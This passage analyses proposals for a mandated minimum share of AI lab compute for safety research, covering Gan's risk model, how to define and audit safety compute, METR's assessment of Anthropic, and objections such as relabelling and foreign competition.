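The speed of learning is 1 when the lab reserves 5 percent of its compute. Half of that learning needs no reserved compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share reserved. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore multiplies that half by about 1.41 and raises the total speed to 1.21. A 25 percent share would raise it to 1.62.

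With a 5 percent share, the lab learns enough in eight months to halve the danger from then on. With a 10 percent share, this takes a little under seven months. If the models themselves became no more dangerous, the danger remaining after a year would be 36 percent of its original level with the 5 percent share and 29 percent with the 10 percent share.

In fact the models do become more dangerous as they improve. Part of the danger builds up every month that the lab has a capable model, and part comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each gain, but also exposes the world to each model for longer. If H is the total of the monthly risks, the probability of catastrophe is

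P = 1 − e^(−H)

In the main example, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Their share of compute can then fall by more than a fifth, from 45 to 35 percent, because each extra unit of compute benefits them less than the one before. Safety's share rises to almost 15 percent. Gan found it better to use more of the safety compute early, since knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

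If the probability starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. H roughly halves in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the results differ mainly because Gan assumed different starting risks.

These probabilities are all estimates. The AI Futures Project judged the risk to be 75 percent and thought that a stricter safety regime would cut it to 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The model therefore relies on a judgement about the effectiveness of safety research, which is the forecast that safety researchers cannot give their managers.

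Gan tested what happens when a regulator has to choose a fixed share of compute for safety before learning how well safety research works. In the cases tested, choosing early was only slightly worse than choosing afterward, as long as safety work did not also advance capabilities. This is a useful answer to a manager who wants a forecast before committing compute, though only for the range of possibilities Gan considered.

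### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The regulator could also take the extra compute from capability research. In Gan's example, each percentage point taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because it also slows the lab down. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees up once it reaches its goal.

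The better choice depends on how easily the lab can switch that compute to serving customers. The table shows how much H falls for each unit of service that customers lose.

| After capability research finishes | Taking compute from customers | Taking it from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

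The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute. A lab that already uses most of its compute for capability research loses less time when it gives up a little of that compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than paying customers. At that level, in the model, it is better to take the compute from capability research even if customers could use all the compute this freed.

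### Deciding what counts as safety research

Gan assumes that a regulator can see how a lab uses its compute and enforce the chosen shares. In practice, the regulator would first have to define safety research. Westover and Sheffield instead defined the capability activities that a rule would limit. They wanted a definition under which restricting these activities would slow AI progress, even if companies reshaped their work to fall outside it. They also wanted experts to agree on how to apply the definition.

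Westover and Sheffield pointed out that counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet these requirements. But the lab would then have no exempt compute for safety research, and a strict limit would restrict outsiders' access to its models. Westover and Sheffield wanted to preserve that access because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempted some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, and suggested dropping one or both of those exemptions if the rule proved too hard to apply.

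A safety floor must also distinguish safety work from harmless work that doesn't make anyone safer, such as some product development. If the rule only required a minimum of non-capability work, a lab could meet it by improving the design of its app.

Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work. Under a minimum safety share, this would prevent a lab from getting credit for commercial work with a small safety benefit. But it could also lead managers trying to reach the minimum to choose narrow safety projects over ones that also make models more useful, such as honesty training.

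Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes a limit easier to enforce, but Sutskever's examples suggest that an experiment that uses little compute can lead to a major advance in capabilities. A floor has a similar problem, because an interpretability team that made a breakthrough with a few chips would barely help its lab reach a compute target. Counting money or staff as well would give the lab more credit for such work.

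### Auditing a lab's compute

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish verified figures for their compute use. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any rule to slow AI development would need such figures, because a lab could otherwise continue prohibited work on unmonitored compute.

In the scheme Dean and Larsen describe, a lab logs every job its chips run. For a research job, the log records who started it, which chips it used and when, the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents it launched. The lab converts the chip hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the lab estimates how much compute sat idle.

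The lab might publish the totals every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of the compute labelled as non-capability research went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 3 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 60 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the lab's own description.

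An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen admitted that this basic version would not stop a lab determined to cheat, for example by renting compute elsewhere or mislabelling capability research. They argued that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even against such a lab. They also wanted companies to publish the figures where a false statement would have consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports or under a specific law. Executives would then have their own reason to check the figures.

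An error of 6 percent may be acceptable for a limit on capability research but could be too large for a minimum share for safety research. If the error is 6 percent of the lab's total compute, it exceeds the 4 percent that non-capability research receives at the start of Dean and Larsen's example. After the change, a lab could report 11 percent when the true figure was 5. The 6 percent is also a prediction, since no lab appears to have tried the scheme.

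### What METR could see and publish

A recent assessment by METR gives some idea of how an audit might work. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, under a policy that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

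METR had access to much more information than the public. Its report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

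Anthropic used its right to redact most of the key evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether any findings depended on the missing material. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions included the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report.

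On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Even so, METR could disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

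METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research, which is the check a safety floor would need most. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped it midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Another team may still do it, since Anthropic had said in September that outside evaluators would monitor measurements such as its compute figures.

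Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to verifying a safety share than it was to METR's main conclusion. An auditor would need to see confidential records, but the public would need only a few percentages, and Anthropic has already published one. The auditor's independence is a bigger concern. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A legal right to the data would make auditors less dependent on a lab's goodwill.

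### Objections to a safety floor

A lab could meet a compute floor by relabelling other work as safety research, just as electricity companies could label routine upgrades as research. Detailed logs would make crude relabelling risky, but they would do less to prevent real safety work of little value, such as running the same benchmark on every slightly different version of a model. This work would count in full because a floor measures compute rather than results. A lab could also assign its oldest chips to safety research, as OpenAI reportedly did, but converting chip-hours to a common unit would reveal how little computation those chips provided.

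Labs may also lack the people or ideas to use so much compute well. If a lab's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and the lab raised safety's share from 5 to 25 percent, its safety researchers would have 20 times as much compute after one year. Few teams could plan useful experiments that quickly. A share that rises in steps at set capability levels, as ptd proposes, would give labs time to hire.

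AI agents could use much of the extra compute, but mainly on problems with clear benchmarks. To protect exploratory research, a lab could set aside part of the compute reserved for safety for problems without a benchmark and let a separate group of reviewers choose the projects.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Suppose a lab moves 10 percent of its compute from customers to safety research, and a fifth of that work helps capability research as much as ordinary capability work would. The effect would be like raising capability research from 50 to 52 percent of compute. In Gan's model, where the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute, the lab would advance about 2 percent faster. That is a small drawback if the safety research is useful, but it would be much larger if most of the work had this effect. Taking the compute from capability research instead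 of customers would offset some of the speedup.

Competitors that ignore the floor are a harder problem. A lab that took compute from capability research could lose its lead to them, so Gan limits the delay to 12 months. Taking the compute from customers would keep the lab's research on schedule but reduce the revenue that helps pay for its next models. Verified figures might encourage voluntary restraint, since each lab could see whether its rivals were keeping their promises. An American law could bind every lab in the country, but not those in China.

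Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, replied that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work, and they might rely on it less as they develop their own methods. The argument also assumes that American capability research slows. A floor that took its compute from customers would leave American models just as capable, so Chinese companies would have as much to copy as before.
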